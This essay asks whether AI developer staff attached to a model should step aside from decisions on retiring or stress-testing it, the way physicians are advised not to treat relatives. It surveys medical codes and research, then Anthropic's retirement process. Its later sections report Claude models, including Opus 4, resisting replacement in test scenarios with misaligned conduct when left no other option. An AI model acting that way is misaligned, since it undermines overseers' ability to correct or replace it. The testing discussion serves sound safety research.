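# The rule against physicians treating relatives, applied to AI staff attached to a model

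## The rule against physicians treating themselves or their families

Medical bodies in the United States, Britain and Australia all give some version of the advice that physicians should not treat themselves or their families. A doctor who loves the patient may judge the case less well than a stranger would, and the patient may find it harder to speak freely. The advice allows exceptions, chiefly for emergencies and minor complaints. Staff at companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) may grow fond of a particular model (a trained AI system, such as the one behind a chatbot), and some of them may help decide what happens to it. Should they stay out of those decisions for the same reasons?

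Recusal means stepping back from a decision because of a tie or interest that could distort one's judgment. Attachment here means a personal bond with one particular model, not a general belief about whether AI systems matter morally. Attached staff are employees or contractors of an AI developer who have such a bond with a model they work on. Retirement means withdrawing a model from service, whether or not the company keeps its weights (the stored numbers that make up the model). In a stress test, staff deliberately put a model in hostile, deceptive or high-pressure situations to find out how it fails.

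### From the 1847 Code to Opinion 1.2.1

The American Medical Association (AMA) addressed the subject in its first Code of Medical Ethics in 1847. *Treating Self or Family*, also from the AMA, reprints the passage alongside the current rule. The passage comes from an article on the services physicians owe one another, which entitled practitioners, their wives and the children still in their care to free treatment from colleagues living nearby. The article's reason was that a sick physician is "usually an incompetent judge of his own case", and that anxiety over a sick wife, child or other dear relative also clouds his judgment and produces "timidity and irresolution in his practice".

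This falls short of a prohibition. The drafters told colleagues to help cheerfully and without charge, but not to visit uninvited, since that might embarrass the household or interfere with its choice of doctor. They did not tell a physician to refuse to treat his own wife. In the 2011 column *The doctor is (always) in*, the president of the North Carolina Medical Board, the state's licensing board, described the 1847 text as advice against treating loved ones. That fairly describes where the argument leads, though it goes a little further than the wording.

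The AMA issued an explicit rule, Opinion 8.19, in 1993, two years after North Carolina's board adopted its own position statement. The AMA's Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs reprinted the opinion in *AMA Code of Medical Ethics' Opinion on Physicians Treating Family Members* (2012). The Council held that physicians generally should not treat themselves or their immediate families. Its main reason was the threat to professional objectivity, which means judging a case on its facts by the profession's standards, without influence from personal feeling. The Council also paid much more attention to the patient than the 1847 drafters had, noting that relatives may hide things from a doctor in the family or go along with treatment they do not want. It set out the exceptions, told physicians not to act as a relative's regular doctor, and ruled out prescribing controlled substances (drugs such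 as opioids, whose supply the law restricts) to oneself or one's family except in an emergency.

In 2016 the AMA modernised the whole Code, and Opinion 8.19 became Opinion 1.2.1. Most of the reasoning survived with light rewording. The opening now mentions patient autonomy and informed consent alongside professional objectivity. The 1993 Council had argued against treating relatives partly because a bad outcome can damage the family relationship and because relatives hesitate to ask for another physician. Under the 2016 version, a physician who does treat a relative has a responsibility to recognise both problems.

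The new text added one duty, requiring a physician who treats a relative to document the care and send the relevant information to the patient's primary care physician. The AMA said at the time that this filled a gap in its guidance. The new text omits two older provisions, the sentence on controlled substances and the advice against serving as a relative's regular doctor. The first omission is odd, because state regulators are strictest about prescribing controlled substances to relatives.

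As far as the public record shows, the 2016 wording still stands in October 2026. The AMA's website carried it unchanged in January. The House of Delegates, the association's policy-making assembly, held its annual meeting in June. The AMA's *Report of Reference Committee on Ethics and Bylaws* (2026), a preliminary record, lists 27 items of business, none with a title about treating oneself or one's family. The House has also declined to adopt at least one proposal to change the policy, a resolution from Missouri. Medical Brief, a medical news site, reports that Kathryn Skimming, a physician who had served on a task force of the ethics council, opposed that resolution. She told the committee that physicians do not always avoid bias when they treat themselves or their families.

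### The reasons on the physician's side

The first concern in Opinion 1.2.1 is that a physician's personal feelings may unduly influence professional decisions when the patient is an immediate relative. The AMA does not specify whether this would lead to too little treatment or too much. The 1847 drafters expected timidity, and therefore too little. The World Medical Association, a federation of national associations, lists both among the risks (WMA, 2022). Out of affection, a physician might put off a painful procedure on his daughter, or he might order every available scan because he is afraid of missing something.

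Closeness may make physicians too cautious or not cautious enough, and they may be unable to notice the bias. They therefore cannot learn to correct for it as they could if it always ran in one direction. Handing the case to someone else does not require knowing which error was likely.

A physician may also fail to probe sensitive matters. Taking a medical history can involve questions about sex, alcohol, drugs and mood, and a doctor may not want to ask her teenage son about these, or may assume that she knows the answers. The same awkwardness may lead her to skip intimate parts of the physical examination, which the AMA mentions separately. Her diagnosis could then be wrong even if her reasoning was sound, because she lacked facts she needed.

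Physicians may also feel obliged to treat their relatives, even when doing so makes them uncomfortable. *Treatment of Self, Family, and other Close Relations*, which gives similar advice to physical therapists from the Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy (FSBPT), attributes this pressure to the relative's request and the practitioner's own drive to help, either of which can be hard to resist. The federation calls the situation a "dual relationship". The more general term is role conflict, a clash between what a person owes as a relative or friend and what they owe as a professional. A surgeon can tell a stranger that she would rather not take the case, but if she tells her brother the same thing, he may see it as disloyal to the family.

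Finally, physicians may treat problems outside their expertise or training. The president of the North Carolina board gave a mild example in the 2011 column. A physician is on holiday with her family, more than an hour's drive from the nearest urgent care clinic, when her son complains of a sore ear. He has swimmer's ear, which she does not normally treat, and she phones a nearby pharmacy for drops. The president wrote that the board would generally accept this, ideally with a brief note for the record. The concern is that physicians will be just as ready to treat a problem where a non-specialist can do real damage.

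Easy access to medical tools can lead a physician to harm himself even when no anxiety or affection clouds his judgment. The column also describes a colleague who had no symptoms but ran a blood test on himself out of curiosity. The result was falsely elevated, and he went through several biopsies because of it. One anecdote is little evidence of how common such cases are.

### The reasons on the patient's side

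A patient may also be reluctant to disclose sensitive information to a relative, or to undergo an intimate examination by one. The doctor's discretion does not fully solve this, because the doctor is the person the patient wants to keep the secret from. A teenager who would tell a stranger about a pregnancy scare may have good reason not to tell her father.

Patients may also find it harder to refuse care from a relative. The AMA notes in particular that minor children may not feel free to turn down care from a parent, and it asks physicians to avoid providing sensitive or intimate care to relatives, especially to a minor who is uncomfortable with it. Adults have more freedom in principle, but they may still accept a recommendation they doubt, or keep quiet about wanting a different doctor, for fear of giving offence. A husband who rejects his wife's diagnosis still has to live with her,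 which makes refusing harder than leaving a doctor he doesn't know. If he agrees to a treatment mainly to keep the peace, it is doubtful that he has given meaningful informed consent.

These worries about the patient can arise without the worries about the physician, and vice versa. An unconscious patient cannot withhold a secret or suppress an objection, yet the physician's fear for the patient may be at its height. An unusually calm physician might judge a relative's case very well and still never be told about a crucial symptom. A rule-maker who borrows the medical rule for another setting therefore has to check each reason separately, since some may not apply there.

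### What happens to a physician who breaks the rule

Opinion 1.2.1 is ethical guidance, and its central sentence uses the wording "in general, physicians should not". The AMA cannot withdraw a physician's licence. States can, and most do so through a medical board, so the rule's practical force depends on what each state has done with the AMA's text.

*Section 4731.22* of the Ohio Revised Code lists violating any provision of the AMA's code of ethics among the grounds for disciplining a physician, subject to a qualification elsewhere in the statute. This makes the AMA's guidance close to law, but the rule against physicians treating themselves or their families begins with "in general", which makes it hard for a board to decide when a physician has violated it.

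The New Mexico Medical Board's *Guidelines on the Treatment, Including Prescribing, for Self and Family* (2023, revised August 2025) are based on Opinion 1.2.1. They tell physicians not to routinely treat themselves or their immediate families, particularly for chronic or complex conditions. The board uses the guidelines to assess complaints. Penalties range from a letter of concern, through fines and compulsory education, to suspension or loss of the licence for serious or repeated violations.

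The Washington Medical Commission's *Self-Treatment or Treatment of Immediate Family Members* (2022), which the commission reaffirmed in March 2026, credits Opinion 1.2.1 in a footnote, but most of its sentences still follow the 1993 opinion almost word for word. They include the advice against acting as a relative's regular doctor, which the AMA has dropped. The commission also added a restriction that appears in neither AMA version. Outside the permitted exceptions, practitioners should not open their own or their relatives' medical records, and should use the patient portal instead.

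North Carolina combines guidance with a binding ban. The NC Medical Board's *Self-Treatment and Treatment of Family Members* (1991, last amended July 2025) states that physicians should not manage chronic conditions for themselves, their immediate families or others with whom they have significant emotional ties. Physicians who treat any of these people inappropriately may face investigation and discipline. Separately, the state's administrative rules prohibit physicians from prescribing controlled substances to themselves or their immediate families under any circumstance. A physician accused under the board's position statement can argue that the treatment was appropriate, but that argument is of little use against the ban on prescribing controlled substances.

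Other regulators have slightly different rules on controlled substances. New Mexico's board tells physicians never to prescribe them to themselves or their immediate families and makes no allowance for emergencies, so it is stricter than the AMA was in 1993. Washington's legislature prohibits self-prescribing by statute, while the commission only "strongly discourages" prescribing to relatives. The New Mexico board cites the high risk of misuse and the lack of objectivity as its reasons. There is probably also a practical reason, because a prescription leaves a record, and a board can prove that it was written much more easily than it can prove that affection influenced a diagnosis.

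The rules vary by state. Some state boards place no restriction on prescribing for oneself or one's family, according to the NC Medical Board's *Lessons from NCMB's Disciplinary Committee*. Missouri's board told reporters that a physician's obligations are the same whether or not the patient is a relative. When North Carolina's staff informally surveyed about 25 boards in 2011, some relied on the AMA's opinion and others had written their own policies, but even boards with no formal policy reported prosecuting such cases. Physicians also have a financial reason not to treat relatives, because Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, does not pay for a physician's services to an immediate relative.

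### Other professional bodies

*Treatment of Self, Family Members and Close Relations*, a position statement by the Federation of State Medical Boards, covers close personal relations as well as relatives. The federation is the national association of the American licensing boards and does not itself license physicians, so the statement influences practice through the boards and professions that take it up. The physical therapists' federation, for example, cites the statement, which it dates to May 2021, for the claim that practitioners cannot fully carry out many of their responsibilities where an emotional connection exists.

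In Britain the General Medical Council (GMC) registers doctors and sets their professional standards. The current edition of its core guidance, *Good medical practice* (2023), took effect on 30 January 2024 and says doctors "must, wherever possible, avoid" providing medical care to themselves or to anyone with whom they have a close personal relationship. According to the LMC's *Good medical practice 2024 summary*, "must" marks a legal or ethical duty that doctors have to meet or be able to justify not meeting. Pendlebury, a medicolegal consultant at Medical Protection, notes that British doctors may still legally prescribe for themselves and those close to them, although the GMC has warned against it since 2006. The GMC's *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices* is stricter about controlled drugs, which doctors may prescribe in these cases only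 when the treatment is an emergency and no other prescriber is available without delay.

The British rule appears under conflicts of interest in the GMC's *Domain 4*, the part of *Good medical practice* on trust and professionalism. A few lines earlier, the GMC tells doctors who face such a conflict to be open about it, declare it, and be prepared to exclude themselves from decision making, which is effectively recusal. The AMA presents the problem mainly as one of good care between a doctor and a patient, whereas the GMC treats closeness as an interest that can bias a decision, as gifts and hospitality can. An AI company would find the GMC's framing easier to adopt, because most companies already have some procedure for declaring an interest and withdrawing from the decision.

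The Royal Australasian College of Surgeons (RACS) is blunter than either, calling surgical care of family members and other close relations "inappropriate and poor medical practice". Its first reason is that "social and emotional attachments" may unduly influence the surgeon and lead to inadequate assessment and compromised treatment. It lists specific acts as inappropriate, including any operative procedure, psychotherapy, and issuing medical certificates, so surgeons don't have to work out what "treating" covers, a question the AMA leaves largely to the physician. Surgeons who operate on relatives when no life is at risk can face sanctions under the college's code of conduct.

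The WMA takes one of the softer positions. It advises physicians not to act routinely as a relative's primary doctor or take charge of a relative's life-threatening illness, but acknowledges that their help is "frequently beneficial and appreciated". Many physicians would defend treating relatives more strongly. Some who replied to the North Carolina column in 2011 thought the board was interfering with competent professionals. Richard Dickey, an endocrinologist, asked why he should not monitor his wife's thyroid condition, which is within his specialty. Another physician, Phillip Walker, objected that such policies are based on fears of what could happen rather than data on actual events. He wrote that he had never come across a case of actual harm in more than 45 years of hearing the debate.

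## The evidence that closeness impairs medical judgment

Researchers can check Phillip Walker's objection that policies on treating relatives are based on fears rather than data about actual events. They have asked whether physicians who treat relatives feel compromised, whether physicians decide differently for people close to them, and whether those people fare worse. An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A physician may worry about her father's heart failure and still choose the right drugs for him. Another may feel at ease giving his daughter a nonstandard treatment, which may turn out better or worse for her.

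### Whether physicians feel compromised

In *When physicians treat members of their own families* (1991), La Puma and colleagues reported a survey of the whole active medical staff of a large suburban teaching hospital in Illinois. They sent the questionnaire in late 1990, and 465 of the 691 eligible physicians replied. All but four said that relatives had asked them for advice, a diagnosis or treatment. Of those who replied, 83% had prescribed medication for a relative, 80% had diagnosed an illness and 72% had carried out a physical examination. Fewer had taken on larger roles in the hospital, where 15% had served as a relative's main attending physician and 9% had operated on one.

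Of the respondents, 22% had granted a specific request that made them uncomfortable. This figure probably understates how common discomfort was, because it leaves out physicians who felt uncomfortable and refused. On the other hand, it counts physicians rather than requests, so it includes anyone who granted a single such request in a thirty-year career.

A third of the respondents had seen another physician "inappropriately involved" in a relative's care. This figure is harder to interpret because the respondents all worked at one hospital, where a few notorious colleagues could account for many of the reports, and because a physician's disapproval of a colleague doesn't show that the colleague made a mistake.

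*Role conflicts of physicians and their family members* (2001) describes the unease in more detail, but from a much smaller group. The researchers approached the chairs of family medicine departments and interviewed eight senior family physicians by telephone, each of whom had a parent who had fallen seriously ill in the previous five years. All eight talked about their fathers. They described a conflict between the kind of son or daughter and the kind of professional they wanted to be. Their relatives and the other physicians involved added competing expectations.

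*Family Physicians’ Personal Experiences of Their Fathers’ Health Care*, which appears to draw on the same eight interviews, quotes a physician who said "I knew I could not view the situation objectively" and tried to remain just a concerned relative, but stepped in when the problems with the father's care became too obvious to ignore. Another physician challenged an emergency department doctor after finding that the father, who had apparently had a heart attack, had been there almost an hour without being given aspirin.

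These physicians felt compromised, but they also reported noticing lapses by colleagues who had no emotional stake in the case. Their accounts are the only evidence of those lapses. Five of the eight fathers died during the illness or soon after it, and a bereaved son or daughter may judge the hospital unfairly.

Physicians elsewhere describe a similar uncertainty. In focus groups for *Examining Physicians’ Approaches to Treating Relatives in Primary Health Care Centers*, they called treating relatives a grey zone and preferred to decide case by case.

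However, discomfort is a poor measure of impaired judgment. A physician who feels uneasy has at least noticed the conflict and can ask a colleague to take over. If affection distorts judgment without the physician's knowledge, the worst affected physicians could be the ones who report no discomfort.

### Whether physicians decide differently

Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, measured how closely almost 5.9 million people in Sweden followed 63 official guidelines on prescription drugs. About 149,000 of them had what the researchers call access to expertise, meaning they were doctors or had a doctor as a partner, parent or child.

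For each guideline, the researchers identified the people it applied to and checked their pharmacy purchases. One guideline recommends statins, which lower cholesterol, after a heart attack. The researchers counted patients as following it if they bought a statin between 12 and 18 months after leaving hospital. They compared people who were similar in age, sex, income, education and place of residence. They then averaged the results across guidelines, giving more weight to guidelines that apply to more people.

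Patients without a doctor in the close family followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for similar patients who had one. Adherence was lower in the doctors' families for 41 of the 63 guidelines, and 20 of those differences were statistically significant. It was higher for the other 22, but only three of those differences were significant.

Much of the gap comes from doctors' own treatment. The gap grew to 8.4 points when the researchers counted only doctors themselves as having access to expertise, and the gap for relatives fell to 1.8 points when they removed doctors from the sample. That small 1.8-point gap is the relevant figure for how closeness to another person affects decisions.

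The researchers also could not see who wrote each prescription. A doctor's wife who took a drug that the guidelines advise against may have got it from her husband, or from her own physician after discussing it with her husband.

Finkelstein and colleagues find some support for the idea that the gap reflects informed discretion. Doctors may know which guidelines rest on weak evidence or serve someone other than the patient, and be confident enough to depart from them. Among pregnant women, the gap was 2.3 points for drugs they should use only when clearly needed and 1.2 points for drugs they should avoid entirely.

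The gap was widest for antibiotics, at 5.2 points. Under the guidelines, doctors should start with a narrow-spectrum antibiotic, which attacks fewer kinds of bacteria, because heavy use of broader drugs encourages resistance. Starting narrow protects the public, but an individual patient may expect a quicker cure from the broader drug. Maria Polyakova, one of the researchers, suggested in Stanford's *For Doctors, Taking Medical Advice Is Sometimes a Hard Pill to Swallow* that physicians may act as "discretionary decision makers for themselves and their families" because they know which guidelines make sense for them.

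Doctors' families fell short by 2.9 points on guidelines that tell patients to take a drug and by 3.4 points on guidelines that tell patients to avoid one. The researchers considered whether these families are simply more comfortable with taking medicine, but if that were the whole explanation, the shortfall should be mainly on guidelines to avoid a drug.

It is still hard to tell informed discretion from bias in these data. An overconfident doctor would also overrule weak guidelines more readily than strong ones. Among the guidelines for older patients and for specific diagnoses, the gap was almost the same where the evidence was weaker (3.7 points) as where it was stronger (3.4 points). Finkelstein and colleagues cite other research in which practitioners who departed from prescribing guidelines got worse results for their patients, but they leave open whether the departures in Sweden helped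 or harmed patients.

The antibiotic result raises the concern that closeness can lead even a clear-headed physician to favor a relative over strangers. A father who gives his son a broad-spectrum drug for a chest infection may be judging the boy's interests well, but he is putting them ahead of everyone else's. This differs from the AMA's worry that a physician's feelings will lead him to treat a relative badly.

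An experiment, unlike population records, can hold the medical problem constant while changing the person who has it. In *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) gave American primary care physicians one of two clinical scenarios. In each, one treatment offered a better chance of surviving a fatal illness but could cause unpleasant side effects. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians either to choose as if they were the patient or to recommend a treatment to a patient. The physicians recommended the treatment with the lower risk of death to patients more often than they chose it for themselves (reported in Moyer, 2011).

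Because the researchers assigned the questions at random, differences between the two groups of physicians are unlikely to explain this result. But the result does not show that physicians judge their own cases badly, since someone who accepts a higher risk of death to avoid severe side effects may know what she values. Ubel and colleagues advised doctors to ask patients about their preferences and values before recommending anything, which suggests they were at least as worried about what physicians recommend to patients as about what physicians choose for themselves.

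The direction of the difference also varies. In *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, 7% of physicians would themselves accept an intensive cancer therapy with a 1% chance of benefit, but only 3% would recommend it to patients.

*Physicians' views and knowledge on the antibiotic treatment of pneumonia* describes an earlier study of physicians in southern Israel. Over two thirds said they would not want a feeding tube if they had advanced dementia and a feeding disorder, although a high proportion believed that tubes prevent pneumonia and pressure sores. One explanation in the paper is that physicians deciding about their own care feel free of pressure from social norms, their workplace and the patient's family. If that is right, a physician's recommendation to a stranger is not a neutral standard for measuring bias.

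These comparisons are all between the physician and a patient, and none involves a spouse or child. Physicians may choose care for a dying relative that they would not want for themselves. *A qualitative study of conflict experiences of Chinese physicians and nurses* describes staff who chose to "save even when they know it is hopeless" when a relative was dying, despite their training in palliative care. The Hastings Center's *Should Doctors Treat Family Members* mentions an essay by a physician, Dr Fins, about his urge to ignore a do-not-resuscitate order because of his attachment to his father.

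Such accounts bear most directly on the worry behind the medical rule, because the physicians felt affection pulling against their professional judgment. But the accounts have no comparison group, and families with no medical training also find it hard to stop treatment. Even if a physician hands over her father's care, the new doctor will still consult her as one of his relatives.

Surgeons who have operated on people they know provide more direct evidence. Knuth, Bulian and colleagues (2017), in *When You Operate on Friends and Relatives*, sent an online survey to all 16,849 members of a German surgeons' association, and 1,643 completed it. Of these, 1,275 had operated on a friend or relative. Overall, the surgeons accepted such operations willingly and reported no difficulties. Only 10% said they had used a different technique from usual, but 35% had seen other surgeons do so.

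A surgeon can watch many colleagues over a career, so more surgeons would have seen a changed technique than had changed their own, even if everyone was self-aware and honest. Surgeons' failure to notice their own departures from routine may explain part of the difference. Fewer than one member in ten completed the survey, so the respondents may also be unusual. And a different technique need not be a worse one, since a surgeon might take more time over his sister's hernia and do it better. The figures support little more than Knuth and colleagues' conclusion that objectivity "was not guaranteed".

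### Whether patients fare worse

To find out whether closeness harms patients, researchers would need to compare patients treated by a relative with similar patients who had the same condition and were treated by a stranger. None of the studies described here does this. The best designed ones instead test whether people are healthier if they have a doctor in the family.

People with a doctor in the family are usually healthier, but a simple comparison is misleading because doctors tend to come from more educated families. Artmann, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw (2022), in *Do Doctors Improve the Health Care of Their Parents?*, got round this by studying applicants to Dutch medical schools. Until 1999, the Netherlands filled its oversubscribed medical schools by a national lottery, with better odds for applicants with higher school grades. Among applicants with the same odds, chance decided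 who got in, so the parents of winners and losers should be alike on average, except that more of the winners' parents had a child who became a doctor.

In a working paper that preceded the article, Artmann and colleagues (2019) reported that 81% of applicants who won their first lottery later registered as doctors, as did 42% of those who lost it, mostly because they could apply again. After adjustments, winning the first lottery raised the chance of becoming a doctor by 36 percentage points.

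The researchers had to allow for this when they estimated the effect of having a child who is a doctor. Roughly speaking, they divided the difference between winners' and losers' parents by 0.36. For example, if the winners' parents had been 1 percentage point less likely to die than the losers' parents, the estimated effect would have been a reduction of about 2.8 points.

The working paper also shows how misleading simple comparisons can be. In the general population, fathers of doctors were 6.6 percentage points less likely than other fathers to have died by the end of 2018. The difference shrank to 2.7 points among fathers of college graduates and to 1 point among fathers of lottery applicants. When the researchers used the lottery result, the estimated effects on fathers' and mothers' mortality were close to zero and not statistically significant. The published article, which covers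 the parents of almost 22,000 applicants, concludes that informal access to medical expertise is not an important cause of differences in mortality or health care use.

Chen, Persson and Polyakova (2022) took a more favourable view of doctors in the family in *The Roots of Health Inequality and the Value of Intrafamily Expertise*. They studied 743 applicants to Swedish medical schools who entered admission lotteries between 2007 and 2010, and 7,247 of their relatives. Eight years after the applicant started medical school, the older relatives of lottery winners were 4 percentage points less likely than those of losers to have had a heart attack and 5 points less likely to have had heart failure. Older relatives who needed drugs to prevent heart attacks were 27% more likely to take them. Younger relatives were more likely to have been vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer.

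Eight years is too short to learn much about how long people live, so the researchers also compared families before and after a member took a degree in medicine or law. They used lawyers' families as the comparison group because lawyers have similar incomes and social standing. Twenty-five years after the future doctor began medical school, mortality among the relatives was 10% lower than expected from the comparison with lawyers' families.

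The two teams disagree about why their results differ. Artmann and colleagues point out that the Swedish lottery sample is small and covers a short period. They also tried a similar comparison between doctors' and lawyers' families in the Dutch data. They found significant differences that did not appear in the lottery results, and concluded that the comparison fails to remove the effect of the kinds of families doctors come from. Chen and colleagues point to differences between the two countries' admission systems and health care institutions, so the families in the two studies may have stood to gain by different amounts.

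The Dutch evidence on mortality is stronger, because the Swedish estimate depends on the comparison with lawyers rather than on a lottery. But neither team found that having a doctor in the family makes people less healthy.

That does not justify physicians treating their own relatives, because a doctor can help her family without treating them. According to Artmann and colleagues, she might encourage her parents to go for screening, persuade them to finish a course of treatment, recognise a symptom early, or give their general practitioner information that helps with the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues add that doctors can remind relatives of things they already know and make medical advice easier to trust. In all these cases another physician can examine the patient, make the diagnosis and write the prescription, as the medical rule intends.

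Doctors may also use their standing to get relatives better or faster care. Avinger, McClary and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Standard-of-Care Practices Among Physicians Who Treat Other Physicians*, interviewed 21 physicians about patients who were also physicians. Seventeen agreed that these patients could get privileges that others generally could not, though none said they had altered a treatment plan. The interviews did not cover physicians' relatives, but a doctor who can get an earlier appointment for herself can probably get one for a relative.

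An average over all doctors' families could also hide harm to some patients. If most doctors give their relatives sound advice and a few seriously mismanage an illness, the gains and losses could cancel out, and the researchers would see no effect. If Dutch doctors treat their parents as readily as the Illinois physicians treated their relatives, frequent and serious harm would be hard to reconcile with the Dutch results. But lesser harms, such as an unnecessary scan or a secret that a patient kept from her son, could easily go undetected in data on deaths and costs.

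There is little evidence on how patients fare when relatives treat them, apart from the physicians' own reports. *A family operation* describes an online survey of members of the American Society for Aesthetic Plastic Surgery, to which 465 (30.7%) replied. Of these, 83.9% had performed cosmetic surgery on a spouse or other relative. The main motive, which 67% gave, was the belief that they were the best surgeon for the procedure. Most (94.2%) reported no complications, and 99.5% believed that the patient was satisfied.

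Taken at face value, these figures count against the medical rule, but the 99.5% satisfaction rate is hard to believe. The paper calls it "anomalous for any patient-surgeon sample" and suggests that surgeons who operate on relatives are confident in their own skills and results. The low complication rate is plausible, since the operations were elective and surgeons may have turned down risky cases.

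The researchers asked the surgeons, not the patients, whether the patients were satisfied. A wife who dislikes her new nose may tell a stranger, but she has good reason not to tell the husband who operated on her. He may also be slow to see a fault in his own work on someone he loves. Surgeons with bad results may not have answered the survey at all. Either excellent surgery or the loss of objectivity that the medical rule is meant to guard against could produce figures like these. Someone would have to examine the records or ask the patients in confidence to find out which it was.

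There is little other evidence. *When Physicians Intervene in Their Relatives' Health Care* (2012), a review, found 41 articles published in English from 1950 to 2010, including editorials and letters. Only a few were surveys, with small samples and self-reported answers. The review nonetheless recommended that physicians treat relatives only for short-term or minor illnesses within their scope of practice. A more recent German survey, *General practitioners treating their own family members*, found that nearly all general practitioners take part in treating relatives and often leave the treatment undocumented. It called for research on the quality of this care, which will be difficult where there are no records.

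Walker was largely right that the data on harm are thin, but researchers have hardly looked in the places where harm would show up. There is good evidence that many physicians feel the conflict. The evidence on their decisions is mixed, and some of the departures from routine may be well informed. The medical rule is a precaution against a plausible danger that nobody has measured, and anyone who borrows it for another profession will have to defend it as a precaution.

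## How attachment could change decisions to retire or stress-test a model

A physician who treats her father makes most of the decisions herself. At an AI developer, several people may help decide whether to retire a model or whether it is safe, so affection could influence the outcome at several steps. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published enough about its model retirements for an outsider to follow the main steps.

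### How Anthropic retires a model

Anthropic publishes a list of its models and their dates, *Model deprecations*. An active model has full support, while a legacy model no longer gets updates. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic recommends a replacement and sets a retirement date, after which requests to the model fail. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.

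Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. It also acknowledges four drawbacks of retiring them. Some users value a particular model even when its successor is more capable, and researchers lose the chance to study it. The model might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative of its concerns. Retirement also poses a safety risk, because some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

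Anthropic does not say in either document who proposes a retirement, who approves it, or how much weight each drawback gets. Anyone drafting a recusal rule would need to know this, because an engineer who estimates running costs has much less influence than an executive who sets the date.

When Anthropic deprecates a model, staff interview it about its development and use and record any preferences it expresses about future models. They keep the transcripts and their own analysis in a report. The company does not promise to act on the preferences. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave generally neutral answers about its retirement, but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic then developed a standard protocol and published a support page for people moving between models.

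Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It can therefore bring a retired model back, which makes much of the harm from a mistaken retirement reversible. However, researchers can't recover the months they spent without access, and stored weights don't help users unless the company chooses to run the model again.

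Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company says it kept the model available to all paying subscribers of its chatbot and, on request, to developers. It also gave the model a newsletter, with weekly essays planned for at least three months, which staff review but do not edit before posting. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models.

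### Where attachment could affect a retirement

An employee who is fond of a model could argue for keeping it in service a few months longer. She would not have to mention her feelings, because she could cite the drawbacks of retiring a model that Anthropic recognises. Researchers probably have more to learn from the model, and some customers will be sorry to lose it. Her colleagues could check these claims, but would struggle to tell whether she would have made them about a model she disliked.

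If an employee attached to a model failed to postpone its retirement, she might still win an exception to it. Opus 3 is formally retired, but subscribers can still talk to it. Keeping a retired model available takes money and capacity, so a company has to decide which models deserve it, and staff who love a model will probably make the best case for it.

Staff's affection for a model could also influence its interview. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's answers can depend on the context and on how much it trusts the company. When interviewed, Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside its conversations with users. Staff suggested a blog, and the model agreed. A less sympathetic interviewer might have recorded the same answer without suggesting anything. Neither response is clearly biased, since Anthropic wants to act on such preferences when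 doing so takes few resources.

Attachment could even hasten a retirement. An employee who believed users were mistreating a favourite model might want the company to withdraw it sooner. As with physicians who treat relatives, it is hard to predict which way attachment will bias a decision.

### Where attachment could affect a stress test

Staff can't test everything, so they begin a stress test by choosing a scenario. They might have the model manage a fictional company's email and let it discover that the company plans to replace it, or pose as a user who wants help with a crime. A tester who is attached to the model might choose scenarios she expects it to handle well, perhaps because the others seem unfair or unrealistic to her.

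The team must then decide how much pressure to put on the model. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in fictional scenarios in which the model faced being taken offline and replaced. According to Anthropic, the model argued for its continued existence and strongly preferred ethical ways of doing so, but it engaged in "concerning misaligned behaviors" when the scenario offered no other options. A tester who left the model one acceptable option might have recorded a much milder result from almost the same scenario. She could also have defended her choice, since real situations usually offer such an option.

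Testers also have to decide when to stop a stress test. Models don't respond identically every time, so testers repeat a scenario and count the failures. If a model fails in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in 50 independent runs is 0.99^50, or about 61%. After 300 runs it falls to about 5%. A tester who stops at 50 because the model has behaved well so far will therefore miss the problem more often than not. Attachment might also lead her to end a single long conversation early if the model's replies begin to read like distress.

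Finally, the team has to interpret the results. When a model does something alarming, it may have been pursuing a harmful goal, but it may also have misread an instruction or treated the scenario as fiction. A tester who is attached to the model might accept an innocent explanation too quickly. This error is hard to catch because the innocent explanation is sometimes correct. A tester who dislikes the model, or whose reputation depends on finding failures, could dismiss an innocent explanation too quickly.

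An overly lenient stress test may do more lasting damage than a mistaken retirement. A company that releases a model because of such a test can withdraw the model later but cannot undo what people have already done with it. But a second team can rerun the test before release if the first team kept its scenarios and transcripts.

### Experiments on switching off and striking robots

Researchers have tested whether people hesitate to switch off or hit a machine that seems alive. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), each participant played Mastermind, a code-breaking game, for eight minutes with the help of a cat-like robot. The robot gave either good or poor suggestions and was either agreeable or pushy. The researchers told participants beforehand that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever.

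After the game, the experimenter told each participant by walkie-talkie to switch the robot off, and the robot begged to stay on. Participants could leave it running, but all of them turned it off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds with the intelligent, agreeable robot and 11.8 seconds with the unintelligent, disagreeable one. The robot's intelligence and agreeableness each had a statistically significant effect on the delay.

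These numbers are shaky. The researchers excluded 11 of the 49 participants, mostly because of a software error that made the game too easy. That left only eight people who had played with the intelligent, agreeable robot, and their times varied widely. Bartneck and colleagues advise treating the results "with great care". Curiosity about what the robot would say next may also have caused some of the delay.

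Bartneck later told a reporter that people hesitate especially when the robot would lose its memory or personality, according to Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*. If the same is true of AI staff, a promise to keep the weights might make them less reluctant to retire a model. The 2007 experiment did not test this, because every participant received the same warning about erasure.

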